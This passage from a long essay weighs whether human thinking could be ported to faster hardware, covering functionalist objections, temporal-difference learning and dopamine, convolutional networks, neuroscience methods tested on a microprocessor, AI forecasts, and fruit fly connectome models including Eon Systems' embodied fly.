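Chirimuuta's second condition requires a description that covers all of the brain's known cognitive capacities. This is reasonable for someone who claims that a port is equivalent to a brain, but it demands a lot of someone who only wants to solve a problem faster. A port that could design bridges but not enjoy music would fail Chirimuuta's condition and still be worth having.

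Cao's doubts in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* concern the whole collection of states and processes that make up an ordinary mental life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities tested under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties of the brain will matter for them. Examples include network models of object recognition and hearing, which have had striking success. Chirimuuta's conclusion is also limited to "human-like" intelligence, by which she means the full set of integrated human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, obtained by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She does not rule out that artificial networks have, or will have, an "alien" kind of intelligence.

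Most thinking that people would want to speed up falls between these extremes. Recognising a face takes a fraction of a second, so a model of it can probably omit much slower processes. Cao suggests that synaptic changes may not matter much over a few hundred milliseconds. But a mathematician who works on a proof for six months learns continually. She remembers failed attempts, develops a sense of which methods are promising, and stays interested. Learning depends on chemical processes that current network models leave out, and Chirimuuta notes that those models learn at very different rates from animals. To reproduce the way the mathematician works, and not just her grasp of a single step, a model would have to include some of that chemistry or a substitute for it.

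Modellers also cannot be sure of separating the useful capacities from the rest. In a passage Chirimuuta quotes, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes the line between the brain's information processing and its metabolism as porous. Dopamine, for instance, affects movement and motivation as well as the control of thought, so a modeller who leaves it out to save computing time may lose more than intended. One can take this seriously without abandoning functionalism. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (Godfrey-Smith 2016) argues that functionalists themselves can reject the familiar claims about multiple realizability. If the brain's functions are intricate enough, very few materials may be able to perform them all.

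Someone who only wants the same answers can avoid the problem by giving up the brain's procedure. Cao warns against the common mistake of arguing that problem-solving must be multiply realizable because a person can speak an answer and a screen can display the same one. This shows only that answers can appear in different media, not that the process that produced them can. The warning matters only to those who want a port in the strict sense.

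### The strong and weak forms of the premise

In its strong form, premise 2 says that another material could do everything a brain does. This is probably true in principle of everything that shows up in behaviour. It would be false if the brain relied on physics that no computer can simulate, or on something nonphysical, but there is little evidence for either. It is unproven that people could build such a machine in practice. Cao and Chirimuuta have given good reasons to think that a network of simple spiking units will not be enough, but nobody has shown that including the necessary chemistry would be impractical. Any estimate of a port's speed that assumes the simplest model of a neuron is therefore doubtful.

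The weak form of the premise is only that another material could solve the problems that human thinking solves. This is much easier to defend, because Searle's objection does not apply to it, the chemical and energy arguments barely weaken it, and trained AI systems already confirm it for a wide range of problems. But it gives limited support to the argument for a speed-up. A machine that solves the same problems by another procedure might need many more steps than the brain or many fewer, so comparing neurons with transistors does not predict its speed. Predicting its speed from the brain requires at least part of the strong form, namely that silicon can carry out the procedures behind some useful kind of thinking with little enough biological detail to run quickly.

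## Understanding the brain's procedures well enough to rewrite them

Writing an efficient program that follows one of the brain's procedures requires knowing what the procedure is. This was easy for Pascal when he built his adding machine, because people had long known how to add and taught the steps to children. Nobody has written down the steps by which a chemist thinks of a new synthesis route, and the chemist can't describe them in enough detail to program. Someone would have to find them by studying brains, or guess them and check the guess against a brain.

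### What counts as understanding

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) discusses several standards for understanding a system. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested that people understand a system once they can fix it. A stricter standard for a region of the brain is to describe its inputs, its outputs and what happens in between accurately enough for engineers to replace the region with an artificial part.

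Rewriting a procedure for a computer requires something close to the stricter standard. The description must be precise enough to program, and the program must work as well as the original procedure on problems its author never looked at. "The prefrontal cortex is important for planning" is true but too vague to program. A table of every answer a volunteer gave in an experiment is easy to program, but it can't be used to answer a new question. The child's method for adding 47 and 38 meets the standard because the same steps work for numbers she has never seen.

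A program can pass this test and still work differently from the brain. To show that it uses the same procedure, researchers have to compare more than the answers. They can check whether the program makes the same mistakes, whether it needs as many attempts to learn something, and whether its intermediate results match the activity of brain cells. They have made the most progress with one modest ability, learning to predict rewards.

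### Temporal-difference learning

Animals learn from surprises. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because it already expected food after the light. Leon Kamin discovered this effect in the late 1960s. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this kind of learning as a formula, in which the gap between the expected and the actual outcome determines how much the animal learns. But their formula treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot describe when during a trial the animal expects the food.

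In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the formula so that it works from moment to moment. Their method is *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write its central quantity, the prediction error, as

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here V(t) is the learner's prediction, at moment t, of all the reward still to come. The reward that arrives at that moment is r(t), and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the predictions are right, the prediction now equals the reward now plus the discounted prediction a moment later, and the error is zero. Otherwise the learner corrects its earlier prediction by a fraction α of the error:

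new V(t) = old V(t) + αδ(t)

The learner uses its own next prediction as a stand-in for the final outcome, so it doesn't have to wait for that outcome and then remember which of its predictions to correct.

Suppose a light comes on, a tone follows, and then a monkey gets juice worth 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let both predictions start at 0. On the first trial, the only error comes at the juice. It is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and it raises the prediction at the tone to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone produces an error of 0.5, because the monkey expected nothing at the light and now expects 0.5. That error raises the prediction at the light to 0.25. The juice is then worth 0.5 more than the monkey expected, and this error raises the prediction at the tone to 0.75. The monkey can't predict when the light will come on, so the prediction just before it stays at 0.

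| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The error moves from the juice to the earliest cue that predicts it. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at the time it was expected is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

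Neurons that release dopamine in a monkey's midbrain behave in much the same way. Schultz and colleagues describe a task in which a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of juice. At first, most of these neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not come when it was due, their firing dropped below its normal rate at that moment. Between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

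Researchers had the TD learning algorithm before they recognised its signal in the brain, so they had a precise guess to compare with the recordings. Nobody obtained the algorithm by examining neurons. According to Walker, in *Memory and the Brain*, Dayan realised that the pattern in Schultz's recordings was a signal that artificial intelligence researchers already knew. Starkweather and Uchida describe TD learning as "born in computer science", although its inventors got the idea of learning from prediction errors from experiments on animal behaviour. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, add that programs using TD learning came to play backgammon and chess at master level, so the method works on computers whether or not the brain uses it.

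### Whether the brain really uses it

Some of the best evidence that it does comes from *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025). The team used pulses of light to activate certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, in untrained mice. These neurons influence the dopamine neurons, and in trained mice their activity resembles the prediction V. The dopamine neurons fired when the stimulation began and paused when it stopped. During steady stimulation they fired slightly less than normal, which the formula also predicts, because γV − V is negative when V is constant and γ is less than 1. From the size of the effect, the team estimated γ at 0.53 per second. An earlier study of mice doing a task had found 0.56, although another had found about 0.9.

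The dopamine neurons began to respond in less than 50 milliseconds and peaked between 50 and 100 milliseconds. A modern processor can do the formula's addition, multiplication and subtraction in a few nanoseconds, so it can calculate the error millions of times faster, but it would still have to wait for the juice to be delivered.

Other findings do not fit the standard TD model. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone, with 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 for the other. The 60-second group needed about 94 trials to learn and the 600-second group about 9, so both learned after roughly an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared in a tenth as many trials in the 600-second group. In the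 standard model, the modeller chooses the learning rate α, and nothing in the theory makes it ten times larger when rewards are ten times further apart.

A programmer could make α grow with the time between rewards, but that would only patch the old procedure. Burke and colleagues prefer a different procedure, in which the animal looks back when a reward arrives and learns which cues came before it. Researchers still disagree about whether animals learn this way. Qian and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish the two kinds of learning and found support for forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that their animals may have treated different cues as the same cue. If so, the backward-looking model could also explain the result.

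Dudhabhate and Costa list further problems. Many dopamine neurons do not signal reward errors, some respond when one reward replaces another of equal value, and dopamine helps animals learn associations that involve no reward. They expect the field to either greatly improve the TD account or abandon it. The model's authors also pointed out in 1997 that it needs an internal signal marking how long ago the light came on, and that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of this.

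TD learning is therefore a good program, but perhaps only an approximate description of the brain. The signal it is meant to explain is one of the most intensively studied in neuroscience, in animals learning that a tone means sugar water. After almost thirty years, researchers still disagree about which procedure produces that signal. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to identify the procedures behind mathematical reasoning.

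### Convolutional networks

Engineers borrowed more directly from the brain's visual system. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing the cats bars and edges of light. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, fired when an edge at a particular angle appeared in a particular place. Others, which they called complex cells, also responded to a particular angle, but anywhere in a somewhat larger area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in neighbouring places.

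In 1980 the Japanese computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima built a program from alternating layers of units based on these two types of cell. By the end of the decade, Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a related network to read handwritten postcodes. Both are *convolutional networks*. Each layer slides a small pattern of weights, called a *filter*, across the image and records how well the image matches it at each position.

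For example, if a row of pixels has brightness values 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right gives 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, where the 9 marks the edge. Simple cells do this step. The next step, *pooling*, keeps only the largest value in a group of neighbouring results, so pooling the last three gives 9. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the filter gives 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, and pooling the last three still gives 9. The pooled result shows that there is an edge but does not depend on its exact position within the group, much like the response of a complex cell. Later layers apply filters to these results and can respond to corners, textures and eventually whole objects.

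Engineers departed from the brain where it suited them. A convolutional network uses the same filter at every position in an image, so once it learns to detect a feature in one corner, it can detect it anywhere. A brain has no obvious way to copy the strength of one synapse to thousands of others, so each patch of cortex has to develop its own edge detectors. Convolutional networks are usually trained by *backpropagation*, which compares the network's answer with the correct one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the mistake, and adjusts every weight slightly. Neuroscientists have not found a mechanism in the cortex that clearly does this. A standard convolutional network also passes signals in only one direction, while the visual cortex has many connections from later areas back to earlier ones.

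Despite these differences, the networks came to resemble the brain in ways nobody had programmed. In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognise objects could predict the activity of neurons in the higher visual areas of monkeys. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better it tended to predict that activity. This suggests that training can produce something like the brain's procedure without anyone working it out.

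People and neural networks seem to recognize ordinary photographs in similar ways, but they differ on unfamiliar images. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually called this a cat, while networks trained on ordinary photographs tended to classify it as an elephant.

Convolutional networks are a partial port of the brain's procedure for vision. Engineers kept the brain's layered arrangement of local detectors but replaced its way of learning. It is encouraging that they needed to understand only a little about the visual cortex, but the networks differ too much from the brain's own procedure to be used to estimate how fast that procedure would run on a chip.

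### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

Sutton and Barto started from behaviour, and Hubel and Wiesel saw, through luck or cleverness, a pattern in the cells they recorded. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much the usual methods of neuroscience reveal when researchers simply collect a lot of data and analyse it. They tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that engineers already understand completely. It ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari games console.

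Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording used a simulation built from this reconstruction, which gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. This is better data than any neuroscientist has on any brain. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of an animal.

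An engineer can explain the chip briefly. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, often by sending numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. Then it fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any of their analyses would lead to this explanation.

They first removed one transistor at a time, much as a neurologist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three from starting. Some of the rest mattered to only one game, but no transistor on the chip is specific to a game. Each is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, which one game happened to use and another did not. A careless researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that a certain transistor is responsible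 for *Donkey Kong*.

Next they treated each switch from off to on as a spike and checked whether a transistor's activity depended on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to certain brightness levels, just as neurons in the visual cortex are tuned to certain angles, but none of those they examined had a direct role in setting brightness. Averaging activity over parts of the chip produced rhythms that closely resembled brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

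Some results were correct. Using a method for tracing influence between regions, the researchers found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the result of a calculation, but in one game they missed that the accumulator also affects the registers. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but knowing only that it has a clock is far from knowing how it runs a program.

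A brain differs from this chip in many ways, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely. They simulated only the start of each game, so they never isolated a single operation, which they think would have made removing transistors more informative. They also used fairly traditional methods. Hubel and Wiesel's work shows that recordings from single cells can sometimes lead to a useful idea about the brain's procedure. Still, the chip is easier to study in most respects, since it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment. If a method fails on the chip, there is little reason to trust its results on a brain.

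The study is good evidence against the hope that enough data will make the brain's procedures obvious. It doesn't show whether researchers could recognise a procedure they had already guessed. Jonas and Kording think that testing a guess would be reasonably easy, and that someone who understood binary numbers might well find the chip's adding circuit by looking for it. This is roughly what happened with dopamine. The difficulty is the enormous number of possible guesses about the brain.

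### How much there is left to find

A good guess might be enough if most human intelligence comes from one short learning algorithm, but if it comes from thousands of specialised procedures, researchers may have to repeat the work on dopamine thousands of times. Bostrom's hope in 1998 of finding two or three learning rules depended on the first possibility. Jonas and Kording similarly argue that people may eventually guess the right model if the brain is simple, but that guessing and testing may never find it if the brain is not.

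Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that people can understand, that this algorithm differs fundamentally from today's deep neural networks, and that someone will eventually discover it. He says he doesn't "exactly believe" these assumptions, but argues that if they hold, engineers could plausibly (with a probability above about 25 percent) be less than ten years from running the algorithm on an industrial scale. He also argues that training such a system from scratch might cost under 10 million dollars.

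Byrnes bases his estimate of the time on the history of deep learning. It took seven years to get from AlexNet, a convolutional network that showed in 2012 what the method could do, to GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion adjustable numbers that OpenAI had trained by 2019. Since the chips, the money and much of the expertise would carry over to a new algorithm, he guesses the engineering would take three to six years. He thinks the training runs could plausibly add less than five years.

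Byrnes also explains why a rewritten algorithm should need much less computing than a simulated brain. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take vastly longer to do so by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. Similarly, he notes that some circuits of neurons produce a steady rhythm by sending a wave of activity around a loop. A simulation might have to follow 30 neurons and all their connections, but someone who knew that only the rhythm mattered could replace the circuit with the formula for a sine wave, y = sin(ωt + φ).

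The example shows both why understanding a circuit is useful and how much understanding is required. Real circuits of this kind respond to signals from elsewhere, such as when an animal stumbles, but a plain sine wave does not. A programmer therefore has to know what the rest of the brain uses the circuit for before safely replacing it with the single line.

*[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a 2021 post that cites Byrnes, makes bolder predictions. An overhang occurs when one ingredient is available before another, in this case powerful computers before the right algorithm. The author predicts that the brain's core learning algorithm would fit into a handful of papers about as long and difficult as Einstein's 1905 papers. The algorithm should be running at scale on silicon within ten years of the mathematics becoming public. Within ten more, a start-up should be able to afford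 a version that outperforms the smartest person alive. The author gives no evidence for any of this and mentions deliberately leaving out some technical insights. One commenter gave a 75 percent chance that the algorithm is that compact, but put the chance of it running at scale within ten years at far below 5 percent, because a neuron has many more connections than a transistor.

Chalmers agreed in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was software rather than hardware, and wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. But his conclusion was much more cautious. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Chalmers and the overhang post could both be right about the missing algorithm, since he was describing how long the search might take and the post mostly describes what would happen afterwards.

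### Predictions and events

Chalmers lists Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky later disowned. Neither happened by its predicted date. Vernor Vinge expected intelligence beyond the human level between 2005 and 2030, and Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. As of December 2026, that deadline is still a few years away, and both forecasts look far more reasonable than they did in 2010. Chalmers's own forecast now looks too slow, although 2040 is still more than a decade away.

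The overhang post is harder to judge. Its ten-year periods begin only when someone publishes the brain's learning algorithm, and nobody has. It also predicted that neural networks of the kind available in 2021 would never beat people in every domain, however large they became. That prediction has not strictly failed, because current systems are still worse than people at some things and are not quite the same kind of network. But it was meant to show that progress depended on finding the brain's algorithm, and AI has kept progressing without it.

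*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over the past decade, computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending on computing by a factor of about 2.5, so the available computing almost quadrupled every year. Better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Software therefore mattered nearly as much as hardware, as Chalmers would have expected. But most of the improvement in algorithms came from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs. This shows that engineers could get a very long way without a short algorithm, though the brain may still have one.

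### Trained systems as an alternative

Trained systems now do research-level work, and Genewein and colleagues list several examples from 2026. AI systems constructed a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check, and found almost a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Such work still takes a lot of money and computing. None of these systems got its methods from a study of how a mathematician's brain works.

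This is a serious objection to the brain route. People who want faster mathematics no longer need to wait for neuroscientists to learn how mathematicians think, and investors have less reason to pay for the search. Byrnes set the problem aside by assuming that no unrelated method would produce transformative AI first, but each new result makes that assumption less plausible. Someone may still find the brain's learning algorithm, but by then other methods may have already done much of the work people wanted it for.

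The same results support the broader claim that thinking can run on silicon, at least if we judge thinking by what it produces. The recent proofs show that computers can do something like original mathematical research, whereas in 2010 a sceptic could still say that none had and that perhaps only living brains could. Trained systems therefore weaken the case for porting the brain but strengthen the weak form of premise 2, that another material can solve the problems people solve by thinking. They provide much less evidence about premise 5, because they don't run the mathematician's own procedures.

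Some researchers think we can still learn something important from the brain. Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that language models learn the way people acquire habits, by adjusting slowly over many examples. People also have *explicit memory*, which depends on the hippocampus and can store an event after a single experience. Park holds that long-term planning, reflection on one's own thinking, and symbolic reasoning need this kind of memory and cannot come from statistical learning alone.

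Recent proofs by AI systems have made this argument outdated for symbolic reasoning. Park anticipates part of this reply by comparing a language model that works out 17 × 6 to someone operating an abacus, who follows rules without understanding the numbers. But Pascal's calculator was faster than a clerk without understanding numbers. Park's point about memory is more promising. People learn a great deal from one conversation or one failed experiment, and Byrnes cites the observation that many models train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. If the brain has a better way to learn from little data, it would be useful even to engineers who don't want to copy the brain's other procedures.

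### Having the code

Trained systems also have an advantage over brains that does not depend on their intelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that people have the complete algorithmic description of an AI system, namely its code. Any sufficiently powerful digital computer can run that code. For trained AI, then, premise 2 is true by design, as long as the new hardware is also a digital computer, and premise 3 requires only access to a file.

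An operator can move the system to a faster computer when one becomes available, pause it for a year, or run it more slowly to save power. Extra computing power can make the system run its steps faster or do more of them at once. The operator can also copy the system with everything it has learned, so that after one copy has spent months on a problem, a thousand others can start from the same point. A human expert, by contrast, has to teach each student separately. Genewein and colleagues add that copies of the same system can share what they learn directly, by averaging the adjustments to their weights.

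Analogue circuits can save energy, and machines may also have a disadvantage in how they learn. Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep, abstract models of the world partly because they can take in and give out information only slowly, and that a machine without this limit may never need to form such models. Machines trained on human writing seem to pick up many of our abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether they pick up enough.

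People can have a program's code without understanding it. The file for a large language model contains billions of numbers, and an engineer can move them to a new data centre without knowing how they produce a proof. Researchers who try to explain trained networks face many of the same difficulties as neuroscientists, although they can inspect every number and repeat any experiment. By the standard for rewriting set out above, nobody understands how a language model does mathematics well enough to write a short program that does the same, but nobody has to, because the model is already a long program that does it.

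AI agents recently showed how useful it is to have a program's code when rewriting it. According to Genewein and colleagues, agents translated Bun, a program of about half a million lines, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. The agents could read every step of the original, run both versions and compare the results. We have no such code for the brain. Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, say that even a superintelligent system might not be able to upload a human brain.

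## Copying a brain's wiring: the fruit fly

Someone who can't work out the brain's procedures might still copy the tissue that carries them out. The plan is to scan a brain's structure, give each neuron a rule for when to fire, simulate all the neurons together on a computer, and compare the result with the animal. Researchers have taken this plan furthest with the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons.

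### What counts as an emulation

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a *simulation* if it gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. To count as an *emulation*, a model must also reproduce the internal dynamics behind those outputs.

Their example is a large language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

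The team's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives minimum conditions for an emulation. The model must:

- include nearly all of the brain's neurons;
- connect them according to an accurate map of the synapses;
- represent a variety of cell types;
- treat each neuron as a point neuron or something more detailed;
- work on the timescale of spikes.

"Nearly all" means 90% of the neurons in the full report and 95% in the summary. A model that meets the conditions is only a candidate, because how closely it matches the animal is a separate question. The conditions don't include learning or chemical modulation, so a model that can't remember anything could qualify. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons proposes a stricter standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which no existing model meets. It requires learning, chemical modulation and a virtual body.

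### The map of a fly's brain

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Making one destroys the brain. Technicians stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the wiring of the entire brain of an adult female fly. The map contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took about 33 person-years, with help from fly laboratories and volunteers around the world.

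The team also compared the map with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain. The number of cells of each type and the strong connections largely agreed, so one fly's map is useful for studying others. But the main cells of the mushroom body, which flies need to learn about smells, varied much more. One fly's map is therefore probably a better guide to inborn behaviour than to learning.

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong each synapse is, how long it delays a signal, or how the receiving neuron responds to current, so a modeller has to fill in these details (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

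### From the map to a running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled these gaps in about the simplest way possible. They treated every neuron as a *leaky integrate-and-fire* unit, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added up, and fires when the total gets high enough. Two equations describe each neuron:

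dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input still acting on the neuron. In the first equation, the voltage drifts towards V₀ + g at a rate set by T (20 milliseconds), so without input it returns to rest. In the second, the input fades at a rate set by τ (5 milliseconds).

When another neuron fires, g changes by w after 1.8 milliseconds. The team set w to 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between the two neurons, making it positive if the sending neuron is excitatory and negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, v returns to −52 mV, and the neuron cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

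Suppose neuron A has 100 synapses onto neuron B. One spike from A adds 27.5 mV to g, but g fades before the voltage can catch up. B's voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, peaking about 9 milliseconds later. B needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, so it doesn't. If a second excitatory neuron with 100 synapses onto B fires at the same moment as A, together they make B fire. If the second neuron is inhibitory instead, it cancels A's effect.

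The model's division of neurons into excitatory and inhibitory was partly guesswork. Another group's software had estimated from the microscope images which chemical each synapse releases. Shiu and colleagues counted neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin. Glutamate can have either effect in flies. When the team treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, although they do in real flies.

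The team took the other electrical constants from earlier research and fitted only the 0.275 mV. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

By the minimum conditions above, this model is a borderline emulation. It follows real wiring and works on the timescale of spikes. But all its neurons have the same electrical properties, so its only cell types are excitatory and inhibitory. It has 127,400 neurons, or 91.5% of the number in the finished map, which meets the 90% threshold but not the 95% one. The team used an earlier version of the map, and according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, most of the neurons missing from that version were light-sensing cells.

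### What the model predicted

Shiu and colleagues tested the model against real flies, using light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Their largest test covered 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region. In the model, 11 of these types made MN9 fire when switched on. Switching on 10 of those 11 made real flies extend the proboscis, as did switching on 4 of the 95 types that had not made MN9 fire in the model.

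Some of the predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model also worked for grooming, although the team had tuned it only on feeding. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, only the first group strongly excited this neuron, although the direct connections alone suggest that both would. The second group apparently had less effect because it also excites neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron. Recordings from live flies showed the same difference.

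This is impressive for a model with one fitted number. It suggests that, at least for simple reactions in a fly, the wiring contains much of the procedure, and a crude model of the neuron is enough to reproduce it. Crude neuron models take less computation, so a port that uses them could run faster.

### Where the accuracy figures come from

In the model's best-known result, 91% of 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Most concerned simple questions about particular neurons, such as whether one responds to sugar or whether switching it on extends the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

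Without the test of 106 cell types, the figure falls to 84%. In that test, only 14 types made real flies extend the proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right 87% of the time. The actual model was right about 101 types, or 95%. Of its 11 positive predictions, 10 were correct. That is better evidence than either percentage, because a model that always predicted "no" would have found none of those 10.

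*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced that the company Eon Systems had produced an uploaded fly with "91% behavior accuracy". The announcement doesn't describe any measurement of the fly's behaviour, and the number matches the result for the 2024 model, which had no body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reprinted a claim that the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure most likely comes from the 101 correct answers out of 106. Neither number measures how closely Eon's fly behaves like a real one.

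### Eon's fly with a body

In Eon Systems' video from March 2026, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company, where Shiu is now head of engineering, combined the 2024 brain model with an existing model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body with 87 joints.

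Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals between the brain model and the body. When a leg touches sugar, the program activates the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and when there is dust, it activates the touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain. Two of them steer, one sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding.

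Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, turn the brain model's commands, such as "go left", into joint movements. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, the brain model is an attempt at emulation, but the walking is a simulation.

Eon acknowledges other limits. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They use only a few of these neurons, while a real fly has more than a thousand. The visual system is still "somewhat decorative", because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does. Eon also says the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

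Soon after the announcement, *The digital sphinx*, a paper by Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington, showed that a virtual fly's realistic walking proves little about the nervous system model controlling it. The team attached a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, then trained an artificial network to translate the worm neurons' activity into leg movements. The fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training.

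In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body the way Eon's model is might produce a walking fly. This is a good objection to treating the walking as evidence of an upload. It applies less to the fly's choice of when to groom or eat, since those signals do pass through the mapped wiring, but the 2024 model had already shown that choice without a body. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

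### The male map and the fly that played games

The map behind Eon's fly covers only the brain. The neurons that drive a fly's legs and wings are in the ventral nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026) write in *A connectomics milestone* that this map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

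Much of a fly's control over its body happens in the nerve cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another map of the whole fly nervous system, published in June 2026. In that map, many local circuits work together to coordinate behaviour. A modeller could in principle use such maps to replace Eon's trained controllers with the fly's own wiring.

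Within days of the male map's publication in September 2026, hobbyists were using it to play video games. In one project described in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), each frame of *Doom* stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the controls. In another, Mario jumps around and keeps bumping into walls.

Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most of those whose source he could find do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of one that plays *Beat Saber*, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, said it had been overtrained on one track, did not work on others, and made little use of the picture. Other developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or used backpropagation to change its weights. Mineault writes that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point".

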